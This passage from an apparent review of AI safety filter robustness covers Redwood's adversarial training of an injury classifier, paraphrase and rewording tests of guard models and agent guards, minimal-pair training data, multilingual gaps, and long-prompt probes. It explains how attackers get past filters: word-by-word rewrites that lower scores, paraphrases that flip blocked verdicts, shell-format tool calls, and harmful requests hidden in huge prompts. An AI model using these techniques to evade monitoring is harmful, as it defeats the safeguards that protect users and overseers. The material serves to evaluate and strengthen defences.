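The team tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that they had not selected for injury. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The table's failure rates after filtering give extra weight to prompts for which the filter blocked many completions.

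| Classifier | Threshold | Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | False alarm rate | Failure rate after filtering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) |
| With hand-written examples | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% (0–0.0100%) |
| With paraphrases as well | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% (0–0.0080%) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) |

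Without a filter, about 2.4% of completions were injurious. The baseline filter cut this by a factor of 800, to about 0.003%, before any adversarial training. The later classifiers performed about equally well, with differences far too small to rank them.

The test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the baseline missed only two snippets. It had more room to show harm, but replacing 11% of the ordinary training data with very different text did not measurably raise either error rate. This is a useful result for the method, since developers had reason to worry that the error rates would rise.

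The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and most were unclear cases. All four missed a hint that somebody had died in the past, which Ziegler and colleagues judged technically injurious but far from a direct description. Two other snippets could be read as describing an injury or something else, such as drunkenness. Only the fourth was clearly injurious, because it mentioned a new character who had died. Only the final classifier caught it, but one snippet is not enough to show that adversarial training was the reason.

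### Twice as long to find a failure

Over 14 days, contractors used the tool to attack all four classifiers at their final thresholds. The team assigned each contractor one classifier a day without revealing which. Each successive classifier took longer to fool. A smaller experiment compared attacks on the baseline and final classifiers with and without the tool.

| Average time to find one failure (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
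|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training thus roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, with or without the tool. In an eight-hour day, one contractor with the tool would find about 18 failures of the final classifier, compared with 37 of the baseline. This improvement still fell far short of the original aim, a filter with no failures.

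The tool made attackers 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. The first public versions of the paper reported a tenfold increase in the rate of finding failures, but that figure came from an informal experiment with one contractor and is less reliable than the later measurement.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the rewrites that had got past the others. The final classifier caught most rewrites aimed at earlier classifiers, while rewrites aimed at the final classifier got past the earlier ones nearly as often as they got past it. Adversarial training had therefore removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

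The injuries that got past the final classifier also seemed milder. A researcher rated the severity and clarity of ten rewrites that got past each classifier, without knowing which classifier each one had passed. The worst of the ten that passed the baseline mentioned a character's lost hand, while the worst that passed the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. These are one person's ratings of 40 snippets, so they are weak evidence.

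The results also reflect what the contractors chose to submit, which may not be the worst that the classifier would accept. After about an hour of attempts with the same tool, a researcher on the team produced a snippet in which a character unambiguously dies. The researchers used different tactics from the contractors. Both the average time to a failure and the typical severity of failures therefore depend on who is attacking.

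### The team's second thoughts

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped to raise the filter's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond, but adversarial training had not measurably improved it on ordinary text.

Ziegler gave a harsher assessment in September 2022 in a forum post published under his username, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. He wrote that the team's original announcement had been too positive in tone and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They had fallen well short of building a filter that never failed. He also didn't consider the project a proper negative result, because poor training choices could explain the outcome.

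The post also reported that, at a threshold of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most such rewrites were injurious. dmz concluded that the classifier had failed to fit the adversarial training data, meaning it had not learned to label such texts correctly.

This is compatible with the doubled attack times because the filter blocked any text that scored above 0.2%. Suppose training raises a rewrite's score from 0.1% to 2%. The classifier still rates an injury as very unlikely, but the filter now blocks the rewrite. At this strict threshold, the final classifier missed very few held-out examples of the attacks it had trained on. Training had slightly raised its scores for these texts, but the classifier had not learned that most of them contained injuries.

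The other finding was a description of a death that got past the filter after about 40 minutes. The snippet opens with a gentle scene between two characters. One of them dies in the first few words of the completion, which then trails off into unrelated phrases. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Producing the example took several passes with the tool and involved replacing many of the words with whichever alternatives lowered the score most.

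The snippet found in 40 minutes has almost the same prompt as one that a researcher had earlier found in about an hour. The two may be versions of one discovery, so 40 minutes may understate the time needed to find a blatant failure from scratch. Nobody measured how long it took to find such a failure against the baseline, so it is unclear whether adversarial training made blatant failures any rarer. The snippet does show that the final filter still had them, and that a skilled attacker with a good tool could find one within about an hour.

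### Borderline examples and a broad definition

dmz blamed part of the failure on the examples that contractors had supplied. The team had told them to make the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the completion injurious. The easiest way to do both is to make the injury faint, so most of their examples were borderline. In a typical one, a character's remark implies that somebody's throat was cut the day before. With no blatant failures in the training data, dmz found it unsurprising that training had not removed them.

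The labels support this account. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary test snippets but 10.2% of the adversarial ones, and a classifier learns little from examples whose correct label is in doubt. The ordinary training data contained thousands of clear injuries, but most were probably described in plain words. It lacked clear injuries described in wording that the classifier did not recognise.

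Borderline examples also make the attack times harder to interpret. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, people labelling the test data could not answer "unsure", so many doubtful rewrites were counted as injurious. Contractors tended to submit more doubtful rewrites against the more robust classifiers, so this error probably made the final classifier look easier to fool than it was. The doubling in attack time may therefore understate the improvement against injuries that everybody would recognise.

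Ziegler suggested to Filan that developers use two definitions of failure. They would train the filter on a wide definition, which leaves a margin of safety around clear failures, and judge it by a narrow one that covers only the clear failures. Redwood had used the wide definition for both, so it tested the classifier on cases that should have served as the margin. dmz also suggested paying contractors for the most blatant failures they could find. Both ideas seem sound, but the team did not retrain a classifier on blatant failures, so there is no evidence of how much either would have helped.

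### Few updates and repeated tactics

While contractors produced the tool-assisted rewrites, the team updated the target classifier only once. According to dmz, many contractors found a simple tactic that worked and applied it repeatedly. If the team had retrained after every small batch, the classifier might soon have learned to catch the popular tactics, forcing contractors to try others.

The argument is plausible, since a classifier learns less from thousands of examples of a few tactics than from the same number of examples of many tactics. Ziegler also told Filan that the contractors had used only a handful of strategies and had almost certainly missed others. The researchers' own attacks support this, because they produced more blatant failures with the same tool.

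More frequent updates might not have been enough. If the classifier was too weak to learn from the rewrites it already had, retraining it more often on similar texts would have had limited value. Frequent updates also cover only the rewrites that attackers think of. The team could have tested whether update frequency mattered by spending the same number of contractor hours on one large batch and on many small ones, but they didn't run that comparison. They listed update frequency among the questions they planned to study next.

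### Recognising the attack instead of the injury

The improvement the team measured may also have been narrower than it looked. dmz suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognise signs of its attackers' writing and to flag any text that had them more readily. This would be a shortcut like those that classifiers learn from ordinary data. Rewriting a story one word at a time leaves odd word choices behind, and 62% of the rewrites in the training data were injurious, compared with 10% of ordinary snippets. Odd wording therefore predicted an injury regardless of what the story described.

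A very low threshold makes such a shortcut especially effective, because the classifier only has to raise its score for strange-looking text to 0.2% for the filter to block it. The classifier then does well on further attacks of the same kind but may do no better on an injury described in fluent, natural prose. Ordinary test data wouldn't show the problem, because ordinary stories rarely contain strange-looking text.

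Two results suggest that the shortcut wasn't the whole explanation. The classifiers from the first two rounds had never trained on tool-assisted rewrites, yet contractors with the tool took longer to fool them than to fool the baseline. Something the classifiers had learned from hand-written attacks and paraphrases carried over to a new kind of attack. They may still have learned a telltale sign shared by all the attacks, since contractors may have had the same habits with and without the tool.

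The low scores on held-out rewrites also suggest that the classifier learned the shortcut of associating rewritten text with injury only weakly, if at all. Most of these rewrites were injurious, so a classifier that had fully learned the shortcut would have scored most of them above 50%. This one scored nearly all of them below 50%. A much better test would be an attack unlike anything in the training data, made by new people with a different method. The team had no such test, so the doubled times show robustness only to attacks similar to those in training.

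More rounds could in principle remove the shortcut. Once a classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, contractors have to write texts that look like ordinary stories, and the classifier has to learn about injuries to catch those. dmz expected the same problem to arise with far more capable systems. If the attacks in training aren't strong enough to fool a model, it may learn to defend against those specific attacks without becoming robust in general.

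### A model too small for the text

A reader has to infer some of the missed injuries, such as a wounding from a coded message or a death from a remark about yesterday. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many failures probably came from the limits of a 304-million-parameter model and that a larger one would do substantially better. dmz explained the poor fit the same way, writing that the models had not been capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

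An informal experiment is consistent with this. The team repeated the adversarial examples several times more often in training, so the classifier could see a single injurious example up to 25 times. This seemed to have almost no effect, though it should have helped if the classifier had simply seen too few copies of each example. The result doesn't show whether the model was too small or the examples were bad, since repeating a doubtful label doesn't make it clearer. The published scores for rewrites come from held-out texts, so they also can't show whether the classifier failed to learn its training examples or memorised them without generalising.

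Quintin Pope, a commenter on the post, tried the blatant failure on GPT-3, a far larger model. GPT-3 also got it wrong when he asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but it reliably identified the death when he had it go through the text one step at a time. Nate Thomas, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that this was unsurprising because the team had designed the snippet to fool their own classifier. He argued that judging another model requires attacking it with the same tools and seeing how easily it fails.

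Thomas is right that a text tuned against one classifier is a weak test of another's robustness. But this doesn't fully answer Pope, who pointed out that GPT-3 had made the same mistake when asked directly, even though the snippet wasn't designed to fool it. Reasoning fixed the error, not larger size alone. Pope had also adjusted his instructions after a more standard wording often produced confused reasoning, and he reported results for only this one snippet. His test therefore shows that a model of the time could recognise the injury, but not that a filter built from it would have been hard to fool.

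Such a filter would also have needed a new kind of threshold. A model that reasons and then answers yes or no gives no score to which developers can apply a 0.2% threshold. Pope suggested running the model n times and blocking the text if at least k of the answers were yes. With ten runs, the strictest rule would block a text after a single yes. The team's rewriting tool would have needed changes as well, because it worked by tracking small movements in a score.

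dmz drew a different lesson from the model's size. A classifier that misses an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence has failed through lack of ability, and a bigger model would reduce such failures without teaching anyone much about how to control a capable system. He proposed a task in which only a competent model could fail. The team would count only vividly described injuries, and would train the generator itself to avoid them instead of filtering its output. Since describing an injury vividly takes some skill, a weak model would almost never do it by accident.

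Ziegler and colleagues had been less confident that size would solve the problem, since the best models of 2022 still failed to understand many things that people understand. Later developers trained much larger filters and paid outsiders to attack them, which is closer to the test Thomas had asked for. Redwood did not make the changes it had listed. In reply to another commenter, dmz explained that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks whose answers a program could check.

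## Tests that reword the text and keep the meaning

If a filter gives different verdicts to two texts with the same meaning, it has responded to the wording, and one of the verdicts must be wrong. Researchers can therefore expose errors by rewording a text, even without knowing which verdict is correct. They can also change the meaning while keeping most of the words, to see whether the verdict changes when it should. Both tests let them try phrasings that an ordinary test set would rarely contain.

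### Functional tests for hate speech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers. They defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They took functional testing from software engineering, where testers separately check each thing a program should do. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, they chose 29 functions to test. Eighteen of these cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, questions and misspelled words. The other 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

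The team wrote each harmless case as a contrast to a hateful one, with as few changes as possible. For example, "I love [group]" is the counterpart of "I hate [group]". Most cases came from templates, so the team could insert seven groups into the same sentence. They excluded humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Five annotators then judged every case. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the case and all others from its template. This left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

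The team tested two commercial classifiers, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They also tested two versions of BERT, a language model widely used at the time, which they had trained on different hate speech datasets. The table gives the share of cases each classifier labeled correctly.

| Test cases | Correct verdict | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
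|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 87% | 76% | 100% | 5% |
| Hate with spaces added between letters | Hateful | 44% | 38% | 74% | 23% |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Denials of a hateful statement | Harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Condemnations that quote hate | Harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| All 3,728 cases | | 63% | 60% | 77% | 33% |

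Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged 96% of the sentences that denied a hateful statement, for instance by saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Both versions of BERT made the same mistake almost as often. All three seem to have reacted to phrases typical of hate and missed the words that reversed their meaning. SiftNinja did well on harmless cases mainly because it flagged almost nothing, and it missed 91% of the hateful ones.

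Perspective's overall score of 77% doesn't show these failures. Since 69% of the cases are hateful, a rule that flagged everything would score 69%, more than either version of BERT. The two versions scored almost the same on held-out data from their own datasets, but on HateCheck the first classified 71% of the template cases about disabled people correctly and the second only 37%. These cases differed from those about other groups only in the group's name.

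Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks the particular weaknesses tested. Their cases average nine words and mostly use one device at a time. Both versions of BERT were mediocre on ordinary data, so the results don't show that a nearly perfect filter would fail in the same way. The cases have been public for years, and newer models may have trained on them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applied the design to ten languages.

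### Paraphrases of the same answer

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested rewording on six guard models, which are language models trained as filters. They used two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma, a larger one with 8 or 9 billion parameters and a smaller one with 1 or 2 billion.

The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research. The same model then paraphrased each answer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and tone, and judged which paraphrases meant the same as the original. The guard models scored the original and the paraphrases that passed this check from 0 to 1. A higher score means a safer answer, and a filter would block anything below 0.5.

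An answer counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received a different verdict. Among answers that a guard model had confidently accepted (a score of at least 0.75), only 0.06% to 0.8% flipped, depending on the model. Among those it had confidently blocked (a score of 0.25 or less), 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that the model accepted.

These rates can be high even when a single rewording usually fails. If an answer has ten paraphrases and each independently has a 7% chance of getting through, at least one gets through 52% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds matters most for a system that draws a new answer when one is blocked.

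The rates for blocked answers are also uncertain. Three of the models have rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers were blocked. A flip also means only that the paraphrase and the original received different verdicts, and either verdict could be the wrong one. If a guard model blocks a harmless answer because of one odd word, a paraphrase without that word should get through. Where most answers are harmless, false alarms can make up a large share of blocks, so some of these flips were probably corrections.

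A smaller test avoided this problem. Pinneri and Louizos wrote roughly 20 harmless refusals to answer. The larger Llama Guard gave each wording an average score above 0.95 across many prompts. But with particular prompts, some scored up to 0.99 lower than the standard refusal they paraphrased, so the filter could still block a refusal it nearly always accepted.

### Whether the meaning stays the same

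If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a different verdict may be correct. In one published example, Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence still allows authorised people in and sounds like ordinary security advice, so the different scores are not clearly a mistake.

Pinneri and Louizos used a model to judge whether their paraphrases kept the original meaning, and they tested that model on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the cutoff they adopted, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted as equivalent were close enough in meaning. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs.

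The 64% figure probably understates the quality of the paraphrase sets, because only about a quarter of the rated pairs were equivalent and a model that tries to paraphrase should succeed more often than that. The judge accepted 57% of equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others. If 80% of the candidate paraphrases preserved the meaning, the same rates would make about 96% of the accepted ones correct. However, a failed paraphrase usually resembles the original closely, so the judge may have accepted more than 10% of the failures. Even a few accepted failures matter when a single paraphrase is enough to count an answer as flipped.

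### Training a filter to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also used paraphrases to retrain the guard models, without any human labels. For each set of n paraphrases, they calculated a target score t from the model's own scores p₁ to pₙ. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from that target:

**loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n**

When the researchers used the average of the scores as the target, flips became rare, but largely because the models shifted towards labelling everything safe, and accuracy fell slightly. They preferred a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. It is the 25th percentile if most scores are low and a few are much higher, the 75th if most are high and a few are much lower, and otherwise the 40th, which leans slightly towards blocking.

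Suppose five paraphrases score 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.49, but the target is 0.25, so training teaches the model to block all five. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, the target is 0.75 and training teaches it to accept all five. If the content is harmful, the model then stops catching the two wordings it had caught before. Training for consistency therefore extends the more common verdict to all the paraphrases, so it helps only where the model is already usually right.

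In the experiment it mostly helped. The average flip rate fell by between 45% and 81%, depending on the model. This average gives equal weight to three groups of answers (confidently blocked, confidently accepted and uncertain), so it is not the share of all answers that flipped. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled answers, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five models and was almost unchanged for the sixth. Both versions of ShieldGemma became much more consistent but still judged only 49% of those answers correctly.

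The researchers then tested the models on styles absent from training, such as legal jargon, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. The table shows how often answers flipped for these styles and, for comparison, for ordinary paraphrases.

| Guard model | Blocked answers, ordinary paraphrases | Blocked answers, new styles, before → after training | Accepted answers, ordinary paraphrases | Accepted answers, new styles, before → after training |
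|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 58% → 37% | 0.3% | 6% → 10% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 85% → 27% | 0.8% | 13% → 17% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60% | 20% → 17% | 0.1% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 36% | 27% → 17% | 0.8% | 49% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 42% → 18% | 0.6% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 55% → 25% | 0.5% | 12% → 10% |

Before training, accepted answers flipped at least ten times as often in the new styles as in ordinary paraphrases. This is the study's clearest sign that unusual wording causes errors that ordinary wording does not reveal. It also suggests that paraphrases from a language model are a lenient test, because the model tends to produce common, fluent wordings. But pirate talk is not typical of the rare phrasings that real users produce, so these rates can't be used to estimate the error rate on those phrasings.

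Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the improvement carried over to the new styles. That holds for blocked answers, which flipped less often in all six models after training. Accepted answers flipped more often in three models and less often in the other three. The comparison is also imperfect because training changes a model's scores, which moves some answers between the two groups.

### Guards that judge an agent's actions

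A second set of tests covers AI agents, which act by calling tools such as an email program or a booking system. Developers can add a guard that approves or blocks each call. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 such guards on 1,220 labelled steps. They reworded only the user's request and left the agent's action, its history and the correct verdict unchanged. Each request had six new English versions: one with typing errors, four rewritten in different styles by a language model, and one rewritten by a person.

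They also included a placebo that changed only the spacing, because some models give different verdicts when they process the same text twice. One large open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo. Without this control, random variation would have looked like an effect of the wording.

Rewording had little effect once the researchers subtracted the placebo rate. On average across the six versions, it changed at most 1.4% of any general-purpose model's verdicts. For two guards built specifically for agents, it changed 1.8% and 3.5%. Only one combination of guard and rewording significantly raised the share of missed attacks, by 1.3 percentage points. Translating the requests had larger effects.

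These results look much better than those of Pinneri and Louizos, but the two tests changed and counted different things. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the entire text to be judged and counted an answer as flipped after a single change. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded one part of the input and counted individual verdicts. The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when they removed the request. Its perfect stability therefore doesn't show that it understood the reworded requests, because it could judge these actions without them.

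In *ToolRosetta* (2026), the same researchers, Demirkiran and Ernstberger, reworded the action itself. A program rewrote each tool call as a line of Python or as a shell command (an instruction typed into a terminal). It then converted the result back and kept it only if the tool and all the details matched the original. This check guaranteed that the correct verdict stayed the same, which no paraphrase judge can do.

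General-purpose models again changed little. Four of the five specialised guards did much worse when actions were written as shell commands, with false alarm rates rising by 21 to 47 percentage points on one set of tasks. TS-Guard blocked 8% of harmless actions in the usual format and 29% as shell commands. It also caught more harmful actions, but not enough to make up for the extra false alarms. On another set of tasks, Agent Security Bench, its false alarm rate rose by 38 points. Its training examples had all used the usual format.

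A short program can convert shell commands to the usual format before the guard reads them. This removes the problem completely, but only for commands simple enough to convert. No such program exists for ordinary prose, because it would have to recover the plain meaning of an odd sentence, which is what the filter fails to do.

### Size and stability

The largest general-purpose models were among the most stable in both studies of agents, but size alone does not explain this. Among three related Qwen models, rewording changed the verdicts of the 9-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 4-billion and 27-billion models. Pinneri and Louizos found the smaller guard models less consistent on hand-written refusals and agreements, but on ordinary paraphrases average flip rates differed only modestly: 28% for both Granite models, 30% against 35% for ShieldGemma, and 45% against 51%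 for Llama Guard.

The fifth specialised guard in the shell test, StepGuard, has only 4 billion parameters, yet its error rates barely changed. Its developers had trained it on safe and unsafe actions in the same context, so the context alone did not determine the correct verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to tell which property explains the difference, but the result fits the idea that contrasting examples can make even a small model rely less on surface features.

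### Harmful texts and their harmless twins

A minimal pair applies the same idea to ordinary text by matching a harmful text with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary. A filter that relies only on what the two have in common must classify them the same way, so it gets exactly one right. The word rule for injuries discussed earlier would be wrong half the time on pairs that share the injury words, so training on such pairs removes the benefit of relying on that rule.

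*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open input filter, developed by the company Astroware AI, whose training data depend heavily on such pairs. The developers divided harmful requests into narrow subcategories. For each, they listed the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses most easily confused with it. For example, an arsonist and a fire investigator both write about accelerants.

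A language model then wrote a harmful and a harmless request together on the same topic, copying the length and tone of a real prompt. The harmless request approached the topic from one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensic work. The developers kept both requests, and every later variation of them, in the same part of the data. Otherwise the filter might have been trained on the harmful request and tested on the harmless one, and recognising the topic could have affected the result.

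These twins differ from the originals in more than a few words, so the filter could learn a new shortcut. If harmless twins always sound scholarly, it may learn to accept any prompt with a stated academic purpose. The developers tried to prevent this by adding role play, research pretexts and unusual formatting to both harmful and harmless requests. Pairs made up only part of the 1.26 million training and test prompts, of which 35% were harmful, 48% were harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% were everyday requests.

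### What HaloGuard's scores show

The developers tested two models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on seven public benchmarks. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught. The smaller model averaged 90.9 out of 100 and the larger one 92.1, while the best of the other open filters they tested averaged 87.0. Another of those filters had 27 billion parameters but averaged only 70, which is further evidence that size alone doesn't determine performance.

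The smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, it would wrongly block about 47 prompts for every one it correctly blocked. For the larger model, one table gives a miss rate of 7.7% and a false alarm rate of 4.7%, while another gives 9.6% and 3.5%, so it is unclear whether the extra size reduced misses or false alarms. On English prompts from a separate collection, another table gives the smaller model's false alarm rate as 22.1%, but the accompanying text repeats the 4.3% figure.

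The developers argue that the true miss rate is much lower. They reviewed 1,420 errors against their own rules and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men. Correcting these labels cut the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of the labels they cite look wrong, but they were judging their own product and reviewed only cases where it disagreed with the benchmark. The review left out harmless prompts that both the benchmark and the filter had labeled harmful, so the corrections could only improve the score.

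None of these figures isolates the effect of the pairs. The developers did not train a comparison model without the pairs, and the benchmark scores don't show how often the filter classified both halves of a pair correctly. The high scores could also come from the variety of the training data, the newer underlying model or familiarity with the benchmarks.

Familiarity with the benchmarks may explain the filter's advantage, because the developers modeled their own data on prompts from the training portions of several of them. They say they never used the test portions, but both portions of a benchmark tend to share topics and style. The filter had some of its largest leads on WildGuard and ToxicChat, two of the benchmarks that had supplied prompts, but it scored below several competitors on the original Aegis benchmark, which had also supplied them. It also led by 2.7 to 6.4 points on OpenAI's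 moderation benchmark, which is not among its listed sources, so familiarity probably explains only part of its advantage.

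## Tests that change the setting, language or underlying model

HaloGuard's test data partly resembled its training data, and developers usually also choose a filter using data that resembles its training data. They train several candidates, compare them on validation data (labelled examples held back from the training set) and keep the one with the best score. This works as long as the texts the filter later has to classify resemble the validation data. Several studies have tested what happens when the topic, language, text length or underlying language model changes.

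### Why validation data can pick the wrong filter

One task in the 2026 edition of PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, was to classify reasoning traces as safe or unsafe. Reasoning traces are the steps a language model writes out before it answers. The training traces averaged 40 to 56 steps and were all in one language, while the test traces averaged five steps and came in more than 15 languages. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) gives the scores of four of his methods on both sets.

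| Method | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model trained further on the task | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Search for phrases typical of refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees using 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

The scores are averages of F1 for the safe and unsafe classes. Random guesses in the right proportions would score about 0.5, so XLM-RoBERTa was no better than guessing on the test data. Condrey writes that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, but two of his other methods did worse. Choosing by validation score would still have led to the wrong method, because the simpler word-frequency classifier scored higher on the test. That difference was only 0.05, so the large drop in all four scores is the more reliable finding.

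Another part of the competition shows more clearly how validation misleads. Entrants had to decide whether a person or a language model had written the solution to a problem. All the training problems were mathematical, but 84% of the test problems came from other areas, mostly business. Condrey found that a heading one language model writes before its final answer occurred at a rate of 93.6% in the training data but never appeared in the test data.

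A classifier that used such features scored 0.97 on validation data and 0.69 on the test. Condrey then removed five of them and added seven measures of vocabulary that apply to any text, such as the share of words that occur only once. The new version scored 0.886 on validation data and again 0.69 on the test, so the first version's advantage didn't carry over to texts outside mathematics. The vocabulary measures raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009. They could be calculated for every test text, so the small gain shows that a feature can lose its connection with the label even when it is present.

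Suppose a developer is choosing between two filters. The first is right on 95% of the validation data and the second on 90%. In use, only 20% of the texts resemble that data. On the other 80%, the first filter is right 60% of the time and the second 85%. Overall, the first is right on 67% of texts and the second on 86%, but the developer picks the first because the validation data contain no texts like the other 80%. D'Amour and colleagues' models tied on ordinary tests, but here an ordinary test ranks the worse filter first. The test can't reveal the drop in accuracy because it measures only the source error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

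Condrey got his best results by prompting general-purpose language models without training them on the task. Two Claude models scored 0.85 at telling human from machine solutions, with the decision trees settling their disagreements. In the safety task, he combined several prompts to one Claude model with other signals but scored only 0.66, while the winning team scored 0.75. Avoiding misleading training data therefore helped, but the safety task remained difficult.

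### New languages

The studies of agent guards found that translation is a stronger test than rewording. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests this is because a filter trained only on English examples is never checked during training on where it draws the line between safe and unsafe text in other languages, even if its underlying language model understands them.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compares 20 guard models in English and in Southeast Asian languages. Its measure, AUPRC, summarises precision and the share of harmful texts caught across all thresholds. When the models judged answers, their average score was 5.7 to 5.8 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages. Culture-specific content lowered scores far more, by 36.4 points on prompts in English and 36.2 in the other languages. A developer who only translated an English test set would miss most of this weakness, because it came from the subject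 matter and was just as large in English.

An average over many languages can also hide a complete failure in one of them. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports results by language for the smallest ShieldGemma model and a 4-billion-parameter filter trained for the region. In the table, AUC measures how well a filter's scores separate harmful from harmless texts across all thresholds.

| Language | ShieldGemma 2B: F1 | AUC | False alarm rate | SEA-Guard 4B: F1 | AUC | False alarm rate |
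|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.2 | 79.1 | 2.0% | 79.6 | 88.2 | 27.8% |
| Thai | 29.7 | 76.0 | 2.0% | 81.0 | 88.6 | 21.5% |
| Burmese | 3.1 | 57.2 | 0.0% | 77.0 | 83.8 | 22.3% |

ShieldGemma's F1 was 12.5 points lower in Thai than in English, but its AUC was only 3.1 points lower. It still separated harmful from harmless texts almost as well, but more of the harmful ones scored below the threshold. A lower threshold for Thai could probably recover much of the loss. In Burmese, its F1 was 3.1 with almost no false alarms, so it caught fewer than 2% of the harmful texts. Its AUC was much lower too, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them would also block a lot of harmless text.

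Training for the region nearly removed the gap between languages. Part of SEA-Guard's higher F1 comes from blocking more texts of every kind, since it flagged more than a fifth of the harmless texts in all three languages. That can't explain its higher AUC, so the training also made it better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

*IndicGuard* (2026) describes a separate filter for each of eleven languages. Their accuracy on users' prompts ranged from 83.6% in Tamil to 86.4% in English, so retraining can bring other languages close to the English level. However, an error rate of about 15% would be far too high for a narrow filter on ordinary traffic. Some of the benefit of retraining may carry over to languages absent from training. The filter in *MrGuard* (2025) was trained on languages including Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. It lost less accuracy than competing filters when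 tested on languages outside its training set, including French, Hindi and Japanese.

### Long prompts

Some filters are probes, small classifiers that use the generator's activations instead of reading the text directly. Activations are the internal numbers that the generator computes for each token. The generator has to compute them anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

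The team trained most of the probes without long prompts, then tested them on very long ones. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens and combined a coding question with whole code repositories. For the attacks, the team placed a harmful request before, after or among such repositories. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team instructed to act as a filter.

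| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
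| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails because harmless tokens dilute its average. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +10 and every other token scores −1. Alone, the request averages +10. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still add up to more.

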